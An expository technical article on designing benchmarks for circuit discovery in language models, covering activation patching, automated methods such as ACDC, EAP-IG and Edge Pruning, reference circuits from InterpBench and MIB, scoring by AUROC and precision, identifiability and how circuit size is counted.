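# Designing benchmarks for circuit discovery in language models: contrast pairs, prompt strata and pre-registered tests

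## What circuit discovery is and what a benchmark of it must show

Circuit discovery is the search for the small set of components and connections in a trained neural network that produces one particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what networks do by working out their internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of reverse engineering into taking the network apart, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. Circuit discovery is mostly used for the first step. Early researchers did it by hand, one intervention at a time. Automatic methods have multiplied since 2023, and different methods can return different circuits for the same model and behaviour. A benchmark is a fixed collection of models, prompts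 and scoring rules that researchers can use to compare these methods.

### The computation graph and the circuit

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A transformer's main components are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, small feed-forward networks that transform the information at a single position. Components pass information to one another through the residual stream, a running total that each component takes as input and adds its output to.

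Because of that sum, the input to any component splits exactly into the outputs of all the components before it, plus the encoding of the original tokens. So one can draw the model as a computation graph, in which the heads and MLP blocks are nodes and each edge carries one node's output to another's input. Edges can skip layers, since an output written in the first layer is still in the sum at the last. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has only 12 layers with 12 heads each, yet Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, proposed as the part that produces one behaviour.

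The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

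They then traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. In their account of the core of the circuit, duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary". Other heads support these steps, and some make the correct answer less likely.

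### Activation patching

Watching which heads are active on an IOI sentence would not show which of them matter. For that, researchers intervene. The basic intervention is activation patching, which needs a contrast pair: a clean prompt and a counterfactual prompt that differ in the feature under study. For the clean sentence above, a suitable counterfactual is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer flips to "John". The procedure, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, lay it out, takes three runs of the model:

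1. In the clean run the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher stores every activation, meaning every node's output.
2. In the counterfactual run the model processes the counterfactual prompt, and the researcher stores those activations too.
3. In the patched run the model processes one of the two prompts again, but the researcher overwrites a chosen activation with its value from the other run. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual, and the researcher reads off the new logit difference.

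Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts a counterfactual activation into the clean run. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the activation that was replaced was necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into the counterfactual run. If the preference for "Mary" returns, the clean activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Suppose node C produces the behaviour only when nodes A and B both carry the right signal. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising A or B alone does not restore the behaviour, because the other still carries the counterfactual signal, so denoising finds only C. Now suppose that either A or B is enough for C. Denoising finds all three nodes, while noising A alone changes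 nothing because B still carries the right signal.

GPT-2 small contains the second kind of arrangement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. A researcher who used only noising could have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. A name should come next in both sentences above, so any component that only detects this behaves the same way in both runs, and patching will miss it.

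The same technique can be applied to everything outside a proposed circuit instead of to a single node. Replacing signals in this way is called ablation, and it comes in several kinds. Zero ablation sets the signals to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over a set of prompts. Resample ablation takes them from another prompt, often the counterfactual prompt of the pair. The choice of ablation can change which circuit a method recovers. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because later nodes may depend on the average value of an earlier node's output, and because they found its results noisy.

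Hanna and colleagues write the test of a circuit as a rule for the input of each node $v$:

$$\sum_{(u,v)} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1-i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

The sum runs over all edges into $v$. $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output in the counterfactual run, and $i_{uv}$ is a switch that is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. Setting every switch to 1 gives the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and setting every switch to 0 gives the model on the counterfactual prompt. Faithfulness is how closely the model's behaviour with only the circuit's switches on matches its behaviour with all of them on. Most benchmarks rescale it so that 1 is the full model and 0 is total ablation.

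### How discovery methods search

Finding a circuit now means setting 32,491 switches. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state the goal as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\left[ D\big(p_G(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y\mid x,\tilde{x})\big)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ge c$$

Circuit discovery aims to find the circuit $C$ whose predictions stay closest to the full model's, among all circuits that leave out at least a share $c$ of the edges of the full graph $G$. Closeness is averaged over contrast pairs of clean prompts $x$ and counterfactual prompts $\tilde{x}$. The distance $D$ is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Nobody can try all $2^{32{,}491}$ subgraphs, so every method approximates the search.

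ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts from the full graph and prunes it one edge at a time, working backwards from the output. It switches each edge off and measures how much the KL divergence from the full model rises. If the rise is below a threshold $\tau$, the edge is permanently removed; otherwise ACDC restores it. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Its weaknesses come from being greedy. Each decision depends on the edges already removed, and in one of the paper's experiments, changing the order in which ACDC visited the edges changed the result.

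ACDC is also slow. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the computation it needs as exponential in the number of nodes. This seems to be a mistake, because the algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of tests grows linearly with the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues say. Linear growth is still a problem for CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 3.88 million edges.

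Syed and colleagues replaced the tests with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the gradient, the rate at which a loss $L$ changes as an activation changes. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ the estimated effect of patching is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

which is the size of the change that patching would make, multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients) give this number for every edge at once, and the circuit consists of the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. The estimate is crude. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the estimated and the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Even so, EAP matched circuits found by humans better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

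A gradient describes the loss only near the clean prompt. If the loss is flat there and steep further on, EAP gives an important edge a score near zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), by Hanna and colleagues, addresses this by averaging the gradients at several blends of the two prompts' token embeddings. They found that five steps are enough, so the method takes only a few times as much compute as EAP. EAP-IG also makes the KL divergence usable as a loss. Plain EAP can't use it because the divergence is at its minimum on the unpatched clean prompt, so the gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

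All the gradient scores, like patching one edge at a time, rate each edge as if the others stayed in place. Learned masks avoid this. Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, lets each switch $i_{uv}$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that a node's input can be part clean and part counterfactual, and trains all the switches together by gradient descent. The training objective rewards predictions close to the full model's and penalises open switches. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 determines which edges stay in the circuit. On IOI sentences from 30 templates, the method found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's, at equal faithfulness. The method needs more memory because each node receives its own mixture of signals, so the program must keep all the earlier outputs separately.

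Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, also trains a mask over the edges and has a similar problem. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), could run UGS on only the two smallest of their four natural models.

### Why a wrong circuit can pass

Nobody knows the true circuit in a natural model, meaning one that learned its behaviour from text. A benchmark therefore has to use substitutes for the right answer, and a wrong circuit can pass any one of them.

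One substitute is a circuit that researchers found earlier by hand. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC this way, but acknowledged that the human circuits probably contain superfluous edges and miss important ones. The IOI circuit alone has 1,041 edges by their count. Comparing nodes can also miss important differences, since two circuits can contain the same heads but differ in the connections that make the behaviour work. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both share most of their nodes with the reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits are more faithful on many tasks.

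The other substitute is faithfulness itself, which needs no reference. Wang and colleagues showed its limits on their own circuit. They built a naive version without the backup heads or the heads that push against the answer, and it scored about as well on faithfulness as the full circuit. The difference appeared only when they removed the same groups of heads from the naive circuit and from the whole model, which has the backups and kept much more of its performance. Even for the full circuit, a search for the most damaging set of heads to remove found one that opened a gap of 3.09 between circuit and model, 87% of the original logit difference.

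Redundancy makes a circuit too small, but pooling prompts can put too much into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an equal mixture of addition problems and puzzles about which object is in which box. The addition circuit did not work on the puzzles (faithfulness −0.17), and the puzzle circuit did little for addition (0.12). The single circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the puzzles, at least as good on each as the circuit made for that task. However, 55% of its edges occurred only in the puzzle circuit and 15% only in the addition circuit, so it combined two mechanisms that could not have been distinguished from the scores alone.

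### Three questions

Much of the confusion over such results comes from treating questions that need different evidence as if they were the same. Benchmark designers have to decide which of these questions their benchmark is for.

The most modest question is whether a given circuit is faithful, and measurement can answer it for one set of prompts, one kind of ablation and one metric. Wang and colleagues' circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI sentences from their 15 templates, with mean ablation. That result doesn't show how much the circuit would keep on sentences from any other template.

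Comparing discovery methods requires averages over many tasks and models, which MIB is designed to provide. It scores each method's circuits at many sizes so that no method benefits from a lucky threshold. It also includes random circuits as a baseline and keeps a private test set. EAP-IG scored best on average. Such a ranking can be sound even though nobody knows the true circuits, as long as the score tracks what researchers care about. The ranking also depends on the test conditions. Circuits found with counterfactual activations outscored those found with average activations, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the test itself used counterfactual activations. More surprisingly, measuring every edge's effect exactly by patching did not always beat faster estimates of the same effect. Mueller and colleagues had run the exact method on fewer examples because it requires more compute,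 and they add that the effects of single edges may poorly predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

It is much harder to show that the circuit is the mechanism, the computation by which the model actually produces the behaviour. High faithfulness does not establish this, as the mixed circuit shows, and neither does winning on a leaderboard. Showing it requires evidence that the circuit still resembles the model under further interventions and on other kinds of prompt. Even then, calling it "the" mechanism may be too strong, since structurally different circuits can carry out the same computation. A builder can check the answer directly only in a model made to contain a known circuit, and such models may not resemble natural ones.

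Most of the work in a benchmark goes into keeping an answer to one of these questions from passing as an answer to another. The builder's decisions come in this order:

1. the reference answer, if there is one;
2. the units of a circuit and the measure of its size;
3. the contrast pairs;
4. the division of the prompts into strata, groups that share a property such as template or complexity;
5. the faithfulness score;
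6. the further tests a circuit must pass;
7. the statistics for uncertainty and for comparing methods;
8. the plan, fixed before anyone sees the results.

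## Choosing a reference answer: models with known circuits and circuits found by researchers

A reference circuit is the correct answer against which a benchmark scores discovered circuits. Builders can reuse a circuit that researchers found by hand in a natural model, compile a program into a transformer, or train a transformer to contain a circuit they chose. They can also do without a reference and score behaviour alone. Circuits from natural models are more realistic than built-in ones, but less certain to be correct. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

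### Circuits found by hand

The usual references are three circuits that researchers found by hand: the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits. The Greater-Than circuit comes from the year-span task on which Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC. The Docstring circuit completes Python documentation in a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP blocks. If an automatic method recovers one of these circuits, the agreement between two separate investigations is evidence for both.

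When a method disagrees with a circuit found by researchers, the result is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have made the mistake. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked the IOI circuit by patching each node of GPT-2 small with its activation from another prompt and counting how often the output changed, over 10,000 prompts. Nodes in the circuit changed it 2.8% of the time on average, and nodes outside it 0.9%, but some outside nodes had a larger effect than some inside. Backup heads can hide the effect of patching a single head, so the low averages don't discredit the circuit. The first layer's MLP block is a worse problem. Patching it changed the output 99.9% of the time, but Wang and colleagues had not studied it, and Conmy and colleagues left it out of the reference circuit they used for ACDC. A method that includes this block is therefore marked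 down, even though the block plainly matters.

### Compiling a circuit from a program

One way to get a model with a known circuit is to start from the algorithm. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. For example, a RASP program might report at each position what fraction of the tokens so far were "x". It would mark every "x" and then average the marks up to that position, which an attention head can do. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced Tracr partly to create test cases for interpretability tools. Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, so the circuit is known from the way the model was built.

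Compiled models are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no component represents several features at once, whereas components of trained networks often seem to. Gupta and colleagues regard this as a threat to any evaluation on compiled models, since a method could do well by exploiting the zeros. Lindner and colleagues write that their method is limited in expressivity, efficiency and realism, and they expect that nobody will ever use it to compile a full language model.

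### Training a circuit into a model

InterpBench, the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues built, keeps the compiled circuit but replaces the weights. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on RASP programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. The training method is strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). An interchange intervention is another name for resample ablation. The base $b$ is the input that the model processes, and the source $s$ is the input that supplies the replacement activation. Training goes as follows:

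1. Tracr compiles the program. The compiled transformer becomes the high-level model $M^H$, which supplies both the correct outputs and the circuit.
2. The researchers set up a new transformer, the low-level model $M^L$, with more attention heads than the circuit needs. They assign each node of the circuit to a node in the same layer of the new model, choosing the heads at random. The remaining nodes are unaligned, meaning that they should play no part in the task.
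3. The training program draws a base and a source and picks a node $V^H$ of the circuit. It performs the same interchange in both models, and the interchange loss penalises any difference between their outputs:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interchange}} = \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H,b,s,V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L,b,s,\Pi(V^H))\big)$$
Here IntInv is the output after the intervention, and $\Pi(V^H)$ stands for the low-level nodes assigned to $V^H$.
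4. The program then picks an unaligned node $V^L$ and gives it the source activation. The strictness loss penalises the model if its output moves away from $y_b$, the correct answer for the base:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L,b,s,V^L)\big)$$
5. A behaviour loss checks that the model also gives the correct answer with no intervention.

For the 16 models in their main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues repeated these steps until both kinds of intervention gave the required output on 100% of the validation data.

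The fourth step makes the method strict. The older procedure, interchange intervention training, never patches the unaligned nodes, so they can compute anything as long as the final answers are correct. Suppose the model should compute $3x+2$ and has three nodes whose outputs it adds up. The aligned node outputs $3x+2$, while the other two output $x$ and $-x$. Those two cancel, so the answer is correct for every input, and patching the aligned node also gives the correct result. But if the model runs on input $b$ and the node that outputs $x$ is patched with its value from input $s$, the total changes from $3b+2$ to $3b+2+(s-b)$. This node affects the output even though the answer key places it outside the circuit, so a discovery method that correctly reported it would be marked wrong. The strictness loss penalises this change in the output.

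Patching only one unaligned node at a time leaves a loophole, because another node can take over its function, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. For the 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues therefore patched many unaligned nodes at once, each with a probability of 50%, to discourage such backups.

Their checks suggest that the training mostly worked. In the 16 main models and the IOI model, patching an unaligned node changed the output at most 9% of the time, and for most unaligned nodes it never did. Patching most circuit nodes changed the output every time. In the model that copies its input, however, at least one node of the stated circuit had no measurable effect, which matters to anyone who uses that circuit as an answer key. The reference also depends on the type of ablation, since some unaligned nodes affect the output when their activations are set to zero.

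The recipe also fails for some programs. When Tan and colleagues applied it to 30 further programs, 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and one program did not compile in time. They also found a defective model among those that Gupta and colleagues had released. Anyone who trains models this way should reload each one from its saved weights and test it before trusting its answer key.

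### Scoring against known edges

With a known circuit, the builder can count right and wrong edges. Precision is the share of the returned edges that belong to the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's edges that the method returned. Take a model with ten edges, of which A, B, C and D form the reference circuit, and a method that ranks the edges from most to least important like this:

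A, B, x, C, y, z, D, w, v, u

Three of the top four edges are correct, so keeping those four gives a precision and recall of 0.75. Keeping the top seven raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 4/7, or 0.57.

InterpBench and MIB avoid depending on a cut-off by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the share of false edges included, over all cut-offs. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. With four true edges and six false ones, there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs to compare. A and B each rank above all six false edges, C above five and D above three, so 20 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 20/24 ≈ 0.83. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. A score well below 0.5 means that the method tends to rank true edges below false ones.

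When true edges are rare, AUROC can be high even if a method's top-ranked edges are all false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edges are true, and a method ranks 40 false edges first and the 20 true ones right after. Each true edge still ranks above 940 of the 980 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.96. But the top 20 edges are all false, and even the top 60 have a precision of only one third. Circuits are small by design, so a benchmark should report precision as well. Tan and colleagues add average precision, which summarises precision over the whole ranking.

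### What known circuits have shown about the methods

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main models. Besides ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, they ran subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the nodes by gradient descent, and a version of it that learns a mask over the edges. They scored each method by AUROC over edges.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
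| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The effect size is the probability that a random ACDC score is higher than a random score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. ACDC was clearly better than plain EAP and node-level probing, but the data showed no clear difference between ACDC and EAP-IG. For edge-level probing, the effect size was 0.541, which is below the paper's own threshold of 0.56 for a small effect. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that ACDC is substantially better than edge-level probing.

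The p-value of 0.0004 for node-level probing attracted attention because Conmy and colleagues had found the two methods about equally good on hand-found circuits. Gupta and colleagues probably calculated it with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the methods model by model, although their paper names the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. The exact published value, 0.000427, equals $28/2^{16}$, a possible result of the signed-rank test on 16 pairs. With 16 models and an effect size of 0.742, the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test would give about 0.02. The signed-rank test is the better choice because both methods ran on the same models.

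A larger worry is that the results may partly depend on the scoring rule and on how the models were trained. Node-level probing does not rank edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found whenever both of its nodes were found, which adds every false edge between two correct nodes. They also noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. They suggest this as one reason EAP and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients, performed poorly.

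Mueller and colleagues adopted the idea for MIB in 2025. Nobody knows the best score a method could reach on a natural model, so they trained a model with SIIT to implement a simplified IOI circuit. It has six layers of four heads, and its final training run took 70 hours on one H100 processor. EAP-IG-activations scored highest on this model, with an AUROC of 0.81. This variant of EAP-IG blends the activations inside the model, layer by layer, instead of the token embeddings. The embedding version, which did best on average on the natural models, scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP with counterfactual activations at 0.73. Random scores reached 0.44. Exact edge patching, which measures the effects that EAP estimates, scored lowest at 0.28.

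Mueller and colleagues attribute both this low score and the weak results of exact patching on one natural model, Qwen-2.5, to using fewer examples and testing each edge alone. ACDC's good result on InterpBench gives the second explanation some support, because ACDC also patches exactly but takes earlier removals into account. Still, neither explanation fits a score of 0.28 very well. Using fewer examples adds noise, which should pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it. EAP also rates each edge separately, and it did much better. The score may come from some peculiarity of this one model, and checking that would require testing more models.

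Adding models helps only if their circuits differ. Tan and colleagues found that 48 of the 84 released InterpBench models based on RASP programs had the same circuits as eight others. Without these duplicates and the defective model, 35 remain, so an average over all 84 would seem much more reliable than it is.

Duplicates do even more harm when known circuits are used as training data. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, on models with known circuits to predict the circuits of other models. To prevent it from scoring well by memorizing circuits, they grouped models with matching programs or circuits and put each group entirely in either the training data or the test data. The network reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 held-out models, but they didn't test it on natural models.

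### Are trained-in circuits like natural ones?

Gupta and colleagues made two comparisons to address the objection that these models are still artificial. On one task, they measured the KL divergence between the distribution of weights in an MLP block and that of a conventionally trained transformer. It was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the SIIT model. They also ran ACDC at many thresholds, ablated the nodes it rejected, and recorded each model's remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the SIIT models' accuracies had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the conventionally trained models, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr models.

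This shows that SIIT models are more realistic than compiled ones, which is a low standard. The "natural" models in both comparisons were also tiny transformers that learned a single algorithmic task, whereas in a language model thousands of behaviours share the same components. Patching a node of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small changes the output 2.8% of the time on average, while patching most circuit nodes in InterpBench changes it every time. Part of the reason must be that GPT-2 small has redundancy, which SIIT training discourages. InterpBench therefore lacks one of the main things that make circuits hard to find.

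Gupta and colleagues accept that results on such small models may not carry over to large ones. They argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in these models will not give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. They call this a "worst-case analysis", although the small models are really an easy case. By this argument, success on InterpBench is necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

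Even the weaker claim holds only if the artificial models pose no difficulties of their own, and their tiny gradients may be one. MIB also contains an apparent counterexample. Exact edge patching did worse than chance on the trained model, but on IOI in GPT-2 small its circuits stayed closer to the full model's behaviour than any other method's. Faithful circuits are not necessarily correct, so this result doesn't refute the reply, but it does mean that researchers should look for the cause of a failure on a trained model before discarding the method. The artificial models are most useful as a positive control, a case in which a working method ought to succeed.

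### When several circuits are right

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether there is only one right circuit. They borrow the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values is consistent with the data. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the field's tests.

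The researchers chose networks small enough to check every possibility. One was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed all its circuits, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

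Starting from the algorithm didn't settle which one the network runs. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where interchange interventions gave exactly the results that either algorithm predicts. They found 159 exact matches, some for each algorithm. InterpBench uses the same kind of test in training, so passing it does not by itself show that a network runs one algorithm rather than another.

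The ambiguity increased with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These numbers may not apply directly to language models. Méloux and colleagues did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may just be others with idle parts added, although they report that choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the set to one. They also tested circuits by removing the rest of the network, which differs from resample ablation, and a benchmark with several kinds of test might reject many of these circuits. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid interpretations per gate, at least up to four gates,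 so models that learn more tasks may allow fewer alternatives. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why it would. That seems fair, especially since backup heads already give GPT-2 small more than one way to copy a name.

Scoring against a single reference can penalise a valid circuit. Suppose a model computes its answer along two redundant routes, either of which is enough. If the reference lists the edges of one route and a method returns the other, the returned circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but its precision and recall are both zero. High agreement with a hand-found reference is therefore good evidence for the method, while low agreement could mean that the method failed, that the researchers failed, or that each found a different valid circuit.

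Trained models have less of this problem because the strictness loss penalizes any second route through unaligned nodes. That is probably the best argument for using them, and it holds even if they are unrealistic. The protection is incomplete because all three losses act on nodes and outputs. None tests an edge directly, so the edges in the reference answer have weaker support than the nodes.

### Going without a reference

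The remaining option is to use no reference answer. MIB does this for its 11 combinations of a natural model and a task, where it scores only faithfulness. This suits large models and new tasks, for which no hand-found circuit exists, and it doesn't penalize a method for finding a different valid circuit. However, two methods can get the same score for circuits that have no edges in common.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. A benchmark builder who takes this view doesn't need a reference answer. A builder who wants to claim that a method finds the actual mechanism needs more than one model with a known circuit, and MIB has only one. A benchmark should also report scores on known-circuit models separately from scores on natural models. For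 example, information flow routes, a method that rates edges by how similar one node's output is to the next node's input, without any patching, scored 0.71 on MIB's known-circuit model, level with the embedding version of EAP-IG. It was far behind on the natural models, and a single average would have hidden this difference.

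## Choosing the units of a circuit and counting its size

A larger circuit is usually more faithful, and a circuit that keeps the whole model is perfectly faithful, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. But one method may return 20 attention heads, another 800 edges and another 90 learned features, and these sizes cannot be compared until the benchmark defines a common measure.

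### Nodes and edges

Whole nodes are the coarsest unit in common use. GPT-2 small has 156 of them, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so a node circuit is a short list of parts, but it does not show which parts pass information to which. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines language models that grade answers and reports that circuits for different tasks share a much larger fraction of their nodes than of their edges. Some of that gap must be due to chance, because a model has far fewer nodes than edges and random selections of nodes overlap more often. The rest suggests that the tasks use the same components but connect them differently.

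Edges show the connections, but their number depends on how the benchmark draws the graph. An attention head takes three inputs from the residual stream: queries, keys and values. The queries and keys together determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small because they draw a separate edge into each of these inputs. Of these edges, 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output. With a single merged input per head, the same model would have 11,611 edges, and a circuit with 5% of the edges would have about 581 instead of about 1,625.

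The graph also grows quickly with the model. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, count 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. *GKnow* (2026) examines gender bias in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where a circuit of 10,000 edges is under 1% of the graph and one of 100,000 edges is under 7%. Percentages are useful for comparing methods across models, but a benchmark should also report the absolute number of edges, because a circuit that is under 1% of the graph can still be too large for a person to read.

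Size also depends on how faithful the circuit has to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with an adversarially trained one on IOI, using EAP-IG and the graph of 32,491 edges. The standard model needed fewer edges to reach 70% faithfulness, and the two models tied at 80% and 85%. At 90%, the standard model needed 4,000 edges while the adversarially trained model needed 1,000. At 95%, the standard model needed 16,000, about half the graph, while the adversarially trained model needed 2,000. If a benchmark reported size at only one of these levels, the choice of level could change which model had the smaller circuit.

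### A common measure

Mueller and colleagues put nodes, edges and neurons on one scale in MIB. By "neuron" they mean a single dimension of any hidden vector. Keeping a whole node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping some of its neurons counts as keeping each of those edges in part. This gives the weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

The sum runs over the circuit's edges. $N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit, so each edge counts as the fraction of its sender's neurons that are in the circuit. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the model gives a percentage.

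Suppose a circuit keeps 40 outgoing edges from one submodule, but only 96 of that submodule's 768 neurons. Each edge counts as 96/768 = 1/8 of an edge, so the 40 edges count as 5. With all 768 neurons, they would count as 40.

Under this rule, whole nodes add many edges to a circuit, especially nodes in early layers. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small can send its output to the three inputs of each of 132 later heads, to 12 MLP blocks and to the final output, for a total of 409 edges. Four such heads exceed the 1,625 edges of a 5% circuit. A head in the last layer adds only two edges. Mueller and colleagues suspect that node circuits score poorly in MIB because whole nodes add so many edges.

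It is fair to count all those connections in a node circuit, since the circuit leaves them open. But circuits with equal counts may not be equally simple. Forty connections that each carry an eighth of a node's neurons count the same as five complete connections, though they would probably take longer to explain. The formula also doesn't lower the count when a circuit keeps only a few of the receiving node's neurons, and it has no term for token positions.

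### What the test leaves open

A circuit's size is only meaningful if the test keeps exactly the parts that the benchmark counted. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the discovery method selected, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected outgoing edge.

Suppose a circuit contains one edge from each of ten first-layer heads in GPT-2 small. An edge-level test leaves only those 10 edges open, while a source-level test leaves 4,090 open, or 12.6% of the graph. If the benchmark still reports a size of 10 after a source-level test, it omits 4,080 edges that could have contributed to the circuit's score. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies test whole components or source nodes, and in their experiments this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage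 points. A benchmark for edge circuits should test them at edge level. If it has to use a source-level test, it should count all the edges that the test leaves open.

### Token positions

The graphs so far have one copy of each component for the whole prompt, so an edge is open either at every token or at none. But IOI requires different computations at the second "John" and at the last word of the sentence. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors from summing an edge's scores over all positions. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, although it matters at both. And an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank an edge with one large effect.

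They measured both errors on IOI in GPT-2 small. Letting scores of opposite sign cancel changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% of the ranking, while using a different sample of prompts changed only 3.9%. Ranking edges by their total effect instead of by their largest effect at any position changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a different sample.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) gives every component a separate node at each token. It also adds crossing edges, which carry information from one position to another inside an attention head. To score a crossing edge, PEAP replaces a single query, key or value with its counterfactual version, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient of the task metric.

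This works directly only if all prompts have the same length and structure. For other prompts, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" could be labelled "Subject", as could "Black Plague" in another prompt. They add up the scores within each pair of spans, average them over prompts and select a circuit between spans. To test the circuit, they translate each selected edge back into the edges between the actual tokens.

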